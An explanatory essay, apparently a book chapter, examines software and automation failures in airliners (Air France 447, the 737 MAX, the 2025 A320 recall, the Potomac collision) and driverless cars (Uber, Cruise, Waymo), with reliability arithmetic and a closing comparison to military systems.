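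A fair comparison of drones with and without guidance software would have independent reviewers identify what each drone hit in similar weather and jamming. The reviewers would need video of the impact, which a drone can't send after losing its link. Unless a second drone films the strike, the flights on which the software acted alone will leave the least evidence of what the drone hit. Engineers will also have few images of the software's mistakes on those flights to use in retraining.

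## Airliners: Air France 447, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A320 recall of 2025

An airliner carries two crash-resistant recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound. Their records often let investigators establish, second by second, what the software did and what the pilots saw. French investigators recovered both of Air France 447's recorders from the Atlantic floor almost two years after the crash. An attack drone that has lost its radio link usually leaves no record of its last seconds.

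The flight software in these cases followed written rules. On Air France 447, it returned control to pilots who did not recognise what was happening. On the Boeing 737 MAX, it repeatedly pushed the nose down despite the pilots' efforts to raise it. A brief malfunction on an Airbus A320 in 2025 led to a worldwide recall within a month.

### Air France 447: four minutes without an autopilot

An airliner measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, small tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The Airbus A330 has three separate speed measurements so that its computers can compare them. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked its probes, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French civil air accident investigator. All the probes were passing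 through the same cloud, so this was a common-mode failure, and the spare measurements gave little protection.

When the airspeed readings disagreed, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls changed to "alternate law", in which the computers no longer prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The captain had just left for a rest, and two copilots were in the cockpit.

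| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose; the stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously; the copilot selects full power and keeps raising the nose |
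| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; the stall warning then stops, although the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The copilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped because the aircraft was so deeply stalled that the measured speeds became invalid. When the copilot made the right correction, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back, which made it seem as if the correction had caused the stall.

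The blocked probes gave false speeds for only about a minute. By then the copilot's inputs had destabilised an aircraft that had been flying level. BEA found that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and never diagnosed the stall. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but BEA concluded that they had not done so at high altitude.

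These particular failures were not hard to mitigate, because better probes, a clearer stall warning and high-altitude training all make an airliner safer without making it worse at its job. Reliable automation also leaves pilots with too little practice, and that problem is more persistent, as it was for the Patriot's crews.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its maker has to persuade a regulator that dangerous failures are rare enough. How rare a failure must be depends on the harm it could do.

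| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

The last figure comes from a rough calculation that European and American guidance still explains. Airliners had once suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them:

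1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

No maker can test for this directly, since one aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. Instead, engineers work out how individual parts could fail and how often, then combine the rates. Suppose that an aircraft needs at least one of two computers, and that each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit. But if one failure in 100 comes from a fault that the computers share, both will fail about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often. Engineers therefore look for shared power supplies, wiring and software, and sometimes have separate teams build the two computers differently. A separate rule says that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely.

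This arithmetic works for parts that wear out or break at random, but a software error is there from the start and appears whenever certain inputs occur. Regulators therefore ask for evidence of careful development rather than a failure rate for the code itself. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers of the most critical programs must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the code back to a requirement, and show that their tests exercise every decision in the code.

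### The Boeing 737 MAX and a hazard in the wrong class

These safeguards depend on someone classifying each failure correctly. Boeing mounted larger engines on the 737 MAX, farther forward than on earlier 737s, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. To counteract this, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at a steep angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

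On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it again using switches on the control column. MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots released the switches, and it did so more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

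Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic". A single fault is allowed to cause a major failure, so this classification did not require Boeing to use the second sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Boeing's simulator tests moved the tail without reproducing the sensor fault that could cause the movement. In the real accident, that fault also made the control column shake and set off speed and altitude warnings, so the pilots had several apparent problems to sort out.

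During development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. According to a 2020 investigation by a US House committee, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed.

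The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, did not ground the aircraft after the crash. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to remind pilots of the existing procedure for a tail that moves by itself, which is to cut the power to its motor, and Boeing began to correct the software. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a correction, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over an estimated lifetime of several decades. The FAA let the flights continue because it expected the reminder to control the risk until the new software was ready.

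Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the Lion Air flight, killing 157 people. If the fifteen crashes forecast over 45 years were spread evenly, there would be one every three years, and about an 11 per cent chance of at least one in 132 days. The real forecast for those months must have been lower, because airlines had received only a small part of the planned fleet. The second crash could have been bad luck, but the analysis probably missed something, since the reminder was less useful than the FAA had expected. The Ethiopian pilots did cut the power to the tail motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand.

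China grounded the 737 MAX the next day, European regulators on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. The new software compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. These changes do not make the aircraft less useful. The failure was easy to repair once Boeing and the FAA had accepted how dangerous it was.

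### Why learned components fit the method poorly

DO-178C requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Machine-learned programs have no hand-written rules, so engineers cannot trace a requirement such as recognising runways in camera images to particular lines of a neural network's code. Tests that run all the code also prove little, because the network does much the same arithmetic on every image. A handful of images may be enough to run all of it without revealing that the network mistakes a wet motorway for a runway.

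A second neural network also helps less than a second computer. Two networks trained on the same photographs may both misread the same motorway, and engineers cannot reliably calculate how often this will happen.

Regulators have responded by starting with limited uses. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety proposes introducing AI incrementally, beginning with lower-risk applications. It separates programs that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in flight. The first kind is easier to fit into existing rules because engineers can test the same version that flies. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed guidance on trustworthy AI that focuses on systems that assist people or work alongside them, leaving more autonomous systems for later.

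Designers can also use a conventional program to check the output of a learned one. A simple rule could reject any "runway" the network identifies more than 100 metres from where satellite navigation and the airport map place it. The network's errors would then be less dangerous, and the designers could base their safety argument mainly on the rule. This works only if the aircraft has an independent source of data to check against.

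### From a JetBlue flight to 6,000 aircraft

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising from Cancún to Newark when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot corrected the drop after four or five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The aircraft lost about 100 feet in smooth air, but 18 passengers and four cabin crew suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

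Airbus suspected the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which moves the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Airbus alerted airlines on 28 November, 29 days after the incident, and EASA and the FAA issued emergency orders the same day. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which later replaced the European order, explains that in the worst case the fault could move the elevators hard enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

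| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | The JetBlue A320 pitches down |
| 28 November | Airbus sends its alert; EASA and the FAA issue emergency orders |
| 29 November | The European order takes effect: airlines must replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight |
| 17 December | Airbus issues permanent instructions for the replacement |
| 8 July 2026 | EASA keeps the requirement but also allows newer approved versions of the computer |

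The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. EASA's directive required airlines to go back from the faulty version, L104, to L103+, although that article wrongly names L104 as the version to install. On newer aircraft, airlines had to undo a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, while older aircraft needed new hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. Airlines could make up to three flights without passengers to get an unmodified aircraft to a workshop.

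The repair was cheap for many airlines. The FAA estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft on the US register needed it, at three hours of work each. At $85 an hour, the labour would cost $140,250 for the whole American fleet, not counting parts or cancelled flights.

The cause is less certain than the remedy. EASA's directive calls the computer only a "possible contributing factor". Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computer, while BEA's notice says that the drop probably happened as control was switching from one ELAC to another. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that experts disagree about which explanation is right. The two may be compatible, since corrupted data could plausibly have led to the switch. The article also reports that three passengers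 accuse JetBlue of having known about a recurring fault.

The regulators did not have to settle this before they acted. If the update had introduced the weakness, going back to the earlier version would remove it, whatever had triggered the fault on the JetBlue flight. An unnecessary grounding would also have harmed nobody, because the aircraft would only have waited for a few hours. By contrast, the Patriot battery at Dhahran in 1991 remained on duty during the ten days its clock correction took to arrive.

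### Reporting, investigation and grounding

The A320 recall began with an event that was hard to overlook because it injured passengers. Aviation also tries to learn from events that harm no one. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report close calls and their own mistakes through confidential programmes that generally protect them from punishment. NASA runs one of these in the United States and removes names before sharing the reports, so that the regulator cannot identify people it might otherwise have to act against.

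An agency separate from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator investigates accidents. The NTSB can therefore criticise the FAA, though it cannot order the FAA to change anything. BEA states in its reports that their only purpose is to improve safety and that they are "not intended to apportion blame or liability". Courts decide about blame separately and more slowly, and airlines did not wait for them to agree before changing their training. BEA published its final report on Air France 447 three years after the crash. A Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter on 21 May 2026, after a lower court had cleared both in 2023, and the legal battle is set to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

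Regulators can also ground aircraft, either a whole type, as with the 737 MAX, or only those with a particular part, as with the A320. Grounding is most useful before the cause is certain, but that is also when it is hardest to justify to airlines. After the first 737 MAX crash in 2018, the FAA had a plausible explanation and a procedure that seemed adequate, and it chose to wait rather than ground the type.

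### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a regional airliner about to land at Reagan National Airport near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists several causes, beginning with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path.

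The route ran along the Potomac with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the eastern riverbank would pass about 75 feet below an airliner approaching the runway, and less if it strayed towards the middle of the river. Most of the Army pilots the NTSB interviewed wrongly believed that the altitude limit kept them clear of airliners. The helicopter was also above the limit, at about 278 feet when the two aircraft collided, because the Army had not made sure that its pilots understood how far their altimeters could be wrong.

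Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see airliners and avoid them. This had prevented collisions for years, but often only narrowly. The table uses figures from *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chairwoman's testimony to Congress.

| Source of data | Close encounters near the airport | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Radar records | 348 in which helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of an airliner | January 2018 to February 2025 |
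| Software that looks for risky encounters | About 390 a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 |
| Collision-avoidance systems on aircraft | About 15 a month in which the system told a crew to climb or descend | April 2023 to March 2025 |
| Voluntary reports by airline pilots | 85 close calls with helicopters | February 2020 to October 2024 |

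The largest figure exaggerates the danger, since aircraft can safely pass half a mile apart when the pilots can see each other. The 348 encounters within 500 feet are stronger evidence of danger. Before the accident, the FAA had not used the radar records to count close encounters. Its risk-detection software produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA staff reviewed them mainly for breaches of the rules and classed none as a near collision.

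People had noticed the danger without this software. After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same place in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or closing that part of the route. They later asked the FAA to mark dangerous spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" for places on the ground. Controllers filed 520 confidential safety reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023 and told investigators that they felt comfortable doing so. They could not change the route themselves, and the managers who could did not act.

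Army pilots also felt free to raise concerns, yet nobody in the helicopter's brigade had filed a hazard report in the year before the accident. The Army did not collect flight data that would have shown how often its helicopters flew too high. The battalion's safety officer, who was also a pilot, spent about a quarter of his safety work on aviation and the rest on ground safety and occupational health. Protecting people from punishment is evidently not enough to make them report hazards. That protection was also incomplete at the FAA, where some staff feared retaliation and one safety specialist would speak to investigators only after retiring.

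The A320 recall was easier in that one manufacturer could identify one suspect part, an earlier version was available, and regulators had the legal power to require it overnight. Near Washington, the evidence was spread across several databases. The Army did not request the FAA's data, and helicopter operators often did not know they had triggered an alarm in an airliner's cockpit.

On the night of the collision, an alarm in the control tower also drew attention to the two aircraft. The controller responded about six seconds later, some 20 seconds before they collided. Controllers heard these alarms often, and Homendy cites an earlier study of 607 of them that estimated 81 to 87 per cent were nuisance alarms. A rate that high can make people slower to respond to a real alarm. The controller asked whether the helicopter crew could see the airliner and told them to pass behind it. At that moment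 someone in the helicopter pressed a radio switch for 0.8 seconds, and the crew did not hear the words "pass behind".

The airliner's collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the impact, but the airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre in response to that message alone. They would have had to obey the next level of warning, an instruction to climb or descend, but designers had suppressed it below 900 feet during a descent because it would often sound on normal approaches. In the NTSB's simulations, a newer system that could give the instruction down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent. The NTSB asked the FAA to study whether the limit could safely be lowered, because a false instruction close to the ground can be dangerous.

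Closing the helicopter route required no new technology. The FAA removed the section beside the airport from its charts on 14 March 2025, 44 days after the collision and more than a decade after a near miss led controllers to propose the closure.

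## Driverless cars: Uber in 2018, Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025 and 2026

Unlike an airliner, which has pilots, a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over if its software cannot continue safely. The car has to reach a safe fallback state by itself, usually by stopping. Driverless cars use machine-learned programs to recognise vehicles, people and signals, and combine these programs with written rules to plan their movements.

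In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian more than five seconds after its sensors detected her. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a woman and stopped, then dragged her along the road as it pulled over. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reports far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause. But single faults have affected much of its fleet, and two kinds of incident continued after the company updated its software to prevent them.

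### Limits on where and when a car may drive

The developers of an automated car set its "operational design domain", the places, speeds and weather in which it may drive itself. In Tempe, Arizona, Uber let its test cars drive themselves at up to 45 mph on roads it had mapped, but not on highways or in heavy rain or snow, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software would not start outside the mapped routes, but Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to watch for bad weather.

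Waymo describes its cars as "Level 4". NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains that a Level 4 car does all the driving within its limits without human help, and must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails.

Limits on operating conditions make testing more manageable because engineers need evidence only for the conditions within those limits. They protect people only if the software can handle whatever happens under those conditions. Uber's fatal 2018 crash happened on a dry, lit and mapped road, at a permitted speed.

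### Uber: 5.6 seconds from detection to collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from a crosswalk. The Uber car's records show how its software classified her.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Response of the car or its operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | The operator looks down |
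| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around it |
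| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle, in the car's path | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The sensors had detected her in time, but the software could not predict where she was going. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed her steadily crossing the road, and predicted her path from the new label alone. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a bicycle would follow its lane. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

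A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact would have left enough room to stop. The car was then about 48 metres away, and from 44.6 mph it needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had only about 22 metres left.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator. If a crash still seemed unavoidable after that second, the software would not brake hard, even to reduce the impact.

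The design therefore depended on the operator, who had completed the route 73 times with the software in control. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the collision. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed she hadn't touched it in the last 19 minutes, and they concluded that her own phone had distracted her. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for poor supervision and for failing to guard against automation complacency, the well-known tendency to monitor reliable automation less closely, which had also affected the Patriot's crews.

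Uber also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulations assumed perfect sensors.

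After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, allowed hard braking to reduce an impact, and made Volvo's system available alongside its own. None of these changes made the car less useful, so the failures were not hard to mitigate. Uber had not looked for them carefully enough before testing on public roads.

### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

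On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over while she was trapped underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet (six metres). She survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over is often the right response to a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance. The engineering firm Exponent found three errors that led the software to pull over in this case. The software lost track of where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and had the wrong position for the car itself, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

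Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars the following month. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, quotes the company as saying that the car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary". Pulling over may drag someone trapped underneath, but a stationary car may block a fire engine. The safe response depends on what the car has hit, which can be harder to determine after a collision. A cautious rule would keep the car still until the software had accounted for everyone nearby, but it would block roads more often.

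Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits. One reason it gave was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting on the morning after the crash, an omission Cruise later acknowledged. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the company did mention the dragging in its 30-day reporting to NHTSA.

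Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise eventually ceased operations. The DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had reported everything, since the car had dragged an injured person. But because Cruise had not reported everything, officials also had reason to doubt whatever it told them about the repair.

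### One power cut and a fleet that stopped to ask

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than the workers could answer them, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

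Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that robotaxis also blocked one another, so staff might have had to free one before another could move. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. San Francisco told state regulators about three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Waymo paused the service and had its cars pull over and park.

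This was a common-mode failure. Every car ran the same software and relied on the same group of remote workers, so a single event outside the cars could stop many of them at once. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Suppose all 70 are on duty for 1,000 cars and each answer takes a minute. They could then handle 70 requests a minute.

| Average driving time between requests | Requests per minute if no car has to wait | Result |
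|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | About 8 | Almost every car gets an immediate answer |
| 5 minutes | 200 | About 650 cars stand still at any moment, each for about nine minutes |

A test with 50 cars would not have revealed the problem. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations early on, when it was being especially cautious, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The safety engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and not a software failure. That seems right, because the cars did what their designers intended, and the company could have hired more staff or paused the service sooner.

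Waymo's fix was to have its cars request help less often. It can now alert its whole fleet to a regional outage so that cars can cross dark intersections without contacting anyone, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This shortens the queue of requests but removes a human check at intersections where the software might be wrong. California has also adopted rules that let officials close an area to driverless cars in an emergency and require cars already inside to leave, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A car that has stalled while waiting for a response could not leave.

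### The school-bus update

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to NHTSA, traces this to a software release dated 20 August.

Waymo had long programmed its cars to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and would then move off to clear the way. The feature for clearing the way had not caused this behaviour before the release.

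Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It could do this in 12 days because it owned every car and could send the software to them directly. It filed the formal recall on 10 December. The company knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished installing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, alone had documented 19 violations.

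At least one later incident had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the worker got it wrong. It would have been safer for the car to stay stopped without sending the question, whereas in the power cut, waiting for human answers had caused part of the trouble.

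NHTSA has not yet concluded that the update was inadequate. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that reports on such failures. If so, later changes may have worked, although some violations could have gone uncited.

### Closed freeways and narrower limits

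A company that does not yet know how to fix its software can keep its cars away from the conditions that cause problems. In spring 2026, Waymo found that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, while engineers were still working on a permanent fix, according to an NHTSA recall notice.

Waymo did the same when its cars entered freeway construction zones that were closed to traffic and continued at speed. According to another NHTSA notice, it restricted freeway driving as an interim measure. Waymo began releasing new software on 16 June, and the cars returned to freeways on 25 June.

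In similar incidents that autumn, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV banned Waymo from all California freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too. By the end of the month, it had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

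Construction zones cause distribution shift because crews rearrange cones, signs and lanes from one night to the next. An update tested on last month's closures may fail at the next closure. The freeway ban works even if nobody can predict the next layout. It makes journeys slower, but passengers can still travel on ordinary streets.

### Staged release

In staged release, a developer releases a new system to a few users or under easy conditions, watches for problems, and then expands. California builds staged release into its permits for driverless cars. A company first tests with a driver on board, then without one, and needs a further permit to offer a driverless service to the public. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, thirty-six companies had permits to test with a driver, but only Waymo had a permit for driverless deployment.

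Waymo also releases software in stages, but this did not catch the school-bus fault in time. The August version was in broad use by mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. Citations may have been too rare for a small early release to reveal the fault quickly. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week that autumn, according to NHTSA, so they covered roughly 14 million miles between the first of the 12 citations and the last, or about 1.2 million miles per citation. If 5 per cent of the fleet had tested the release first, those cars would have driven 100,000 miles a week and gone 12 weeks, on average, before receiving a citation.

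Staged release is therefore good at catching frequent faults but poor at catching rare ones. Engineers can look for rare faults by testing each new version on recorded or simulated encounters with school buses, but only if it occurs to them that the change might affect how the car responds to school buses.

### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo said in 2025 that its cars have 80 per cent fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers do, and 91 per cent fewer that cause serious injuries, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Its public safety data covered 127 million driverless miles by the end of September 2025, as CleanTechnica reports, and the total has since passed 200 million. Waymo compares its crashes per mile with an estimate, based largely on crashes reported to the police, for human drivers in the areas where it operates.

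Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have 508 over 127 million miles, and an 80 per cent reduction would leave about 102. Bias is a more serious concern, because Waymo produces both the data and the analysis. Its cars avoid some bad weather, and human drivers do not report every crash. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. That average is the right comparison if robotaxis replace a typical mix of drivers, but it does not show that robotaxis are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

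The figures are also averages over all miles, so they do not rule out weaknesses in particular situations, such as near schools. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB and NHTSA opened investigations. The rates also leave out harm without a crash. They do not count a robotaxi that delays a fire engine or passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

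Deaths are too rare for this kind of comparison. The United States has roughly 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars as dangerous as human drivers would average 1.4 deaths in 127 million miles, and there would be about a one in four chance of no deaths over that distance.

### The rule of three

A simple formula shows how many miles without a death would be enough. Treat each mile as an independent trial with the same chance *p* of a death. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

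(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is very small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, a car that drives 300 miles without a failure could still plausibly fail as often as once every 100 miles.

In 2013 the US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car's rate is no higher, its developer would need:

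*n* ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

The required mileage changes slightly from year to year. Based on the NTSB's figure of 36,560 deaths in 2018, it is about 265 million miles. Showing that the cars are at least twice as safe as human drivers would take about 550 million miles. A single death increases the required mileage, even if another driver caused it, because the death rate for human drivers includes deaths of every kind.

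At two million miles a week, a fleet would take more than two and a half years to drive 275 million miles. The calculation assumes that the cars stay the same, but developers update them repeatedly. Waymo released the version with the school-bus fault on 20 August 2025 and began replacing it 11 weeks later, after the fleet would have driven about 22 million miles. If only those miles counted, having no deaths would show only that the death rate was below 13.6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 12 times the human rate.

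The assumption that trials are independent is also doubtful. One mistaken instruction to a whole fleet could cause several fatal crashes in an hour after years without any. Those years would have tested the cars' ordinary driving many times without ever testing that instruction.

Most of the software stays the same after an update, so the old miles should still count, but not in full. Developers can give them more weight if they can show that the update affects only a small part of the car's behaviour. This is hard to show for software whose parts interact, as Waymo found when a change in how its cars predicted traffic made some of them drive past school buses.

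## Why remedies from civilian life work less well in war

Each row of the table pairs a military failure with a civilian one that had a similar cause.

| Failure mode | Military case | Civilian case | Civilian remedy | What obstructs the remedy in combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | A Patriot battery took a Tornado for a missile (2003) | Uber's software kept changing its label for a pedestrian (2018) | Brake when in doubt | Holding fire when in doubt may let a real missile through |
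| Stale data | US records still listed the Minab school as part of a base (2026) | The FAA left a dangerous helicopter route on its charts after a near miss (2013 to 2025) | Correct the chart | Very little for fixed sites; lack of time for moving targets |
| Automation bias | Patriot crews trusted the software's labels (2003) | Uber's operator stopped watching the road (2018) | Build a car that can stop safely by itself | A battery under attack has no safe way to stop |
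| Distribution shift | Both sides in Ukraine use new decoys and disguises | Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones (2026) | Keep the cars off freeways | The enemy helps choose the conditions |
| Common-mode failure | Navy ships shared an IFF fault (2024) | A320s shared a suspect software version (2025) | Ground every affected aircraft | Withdrawing the ships leaves others undefended |
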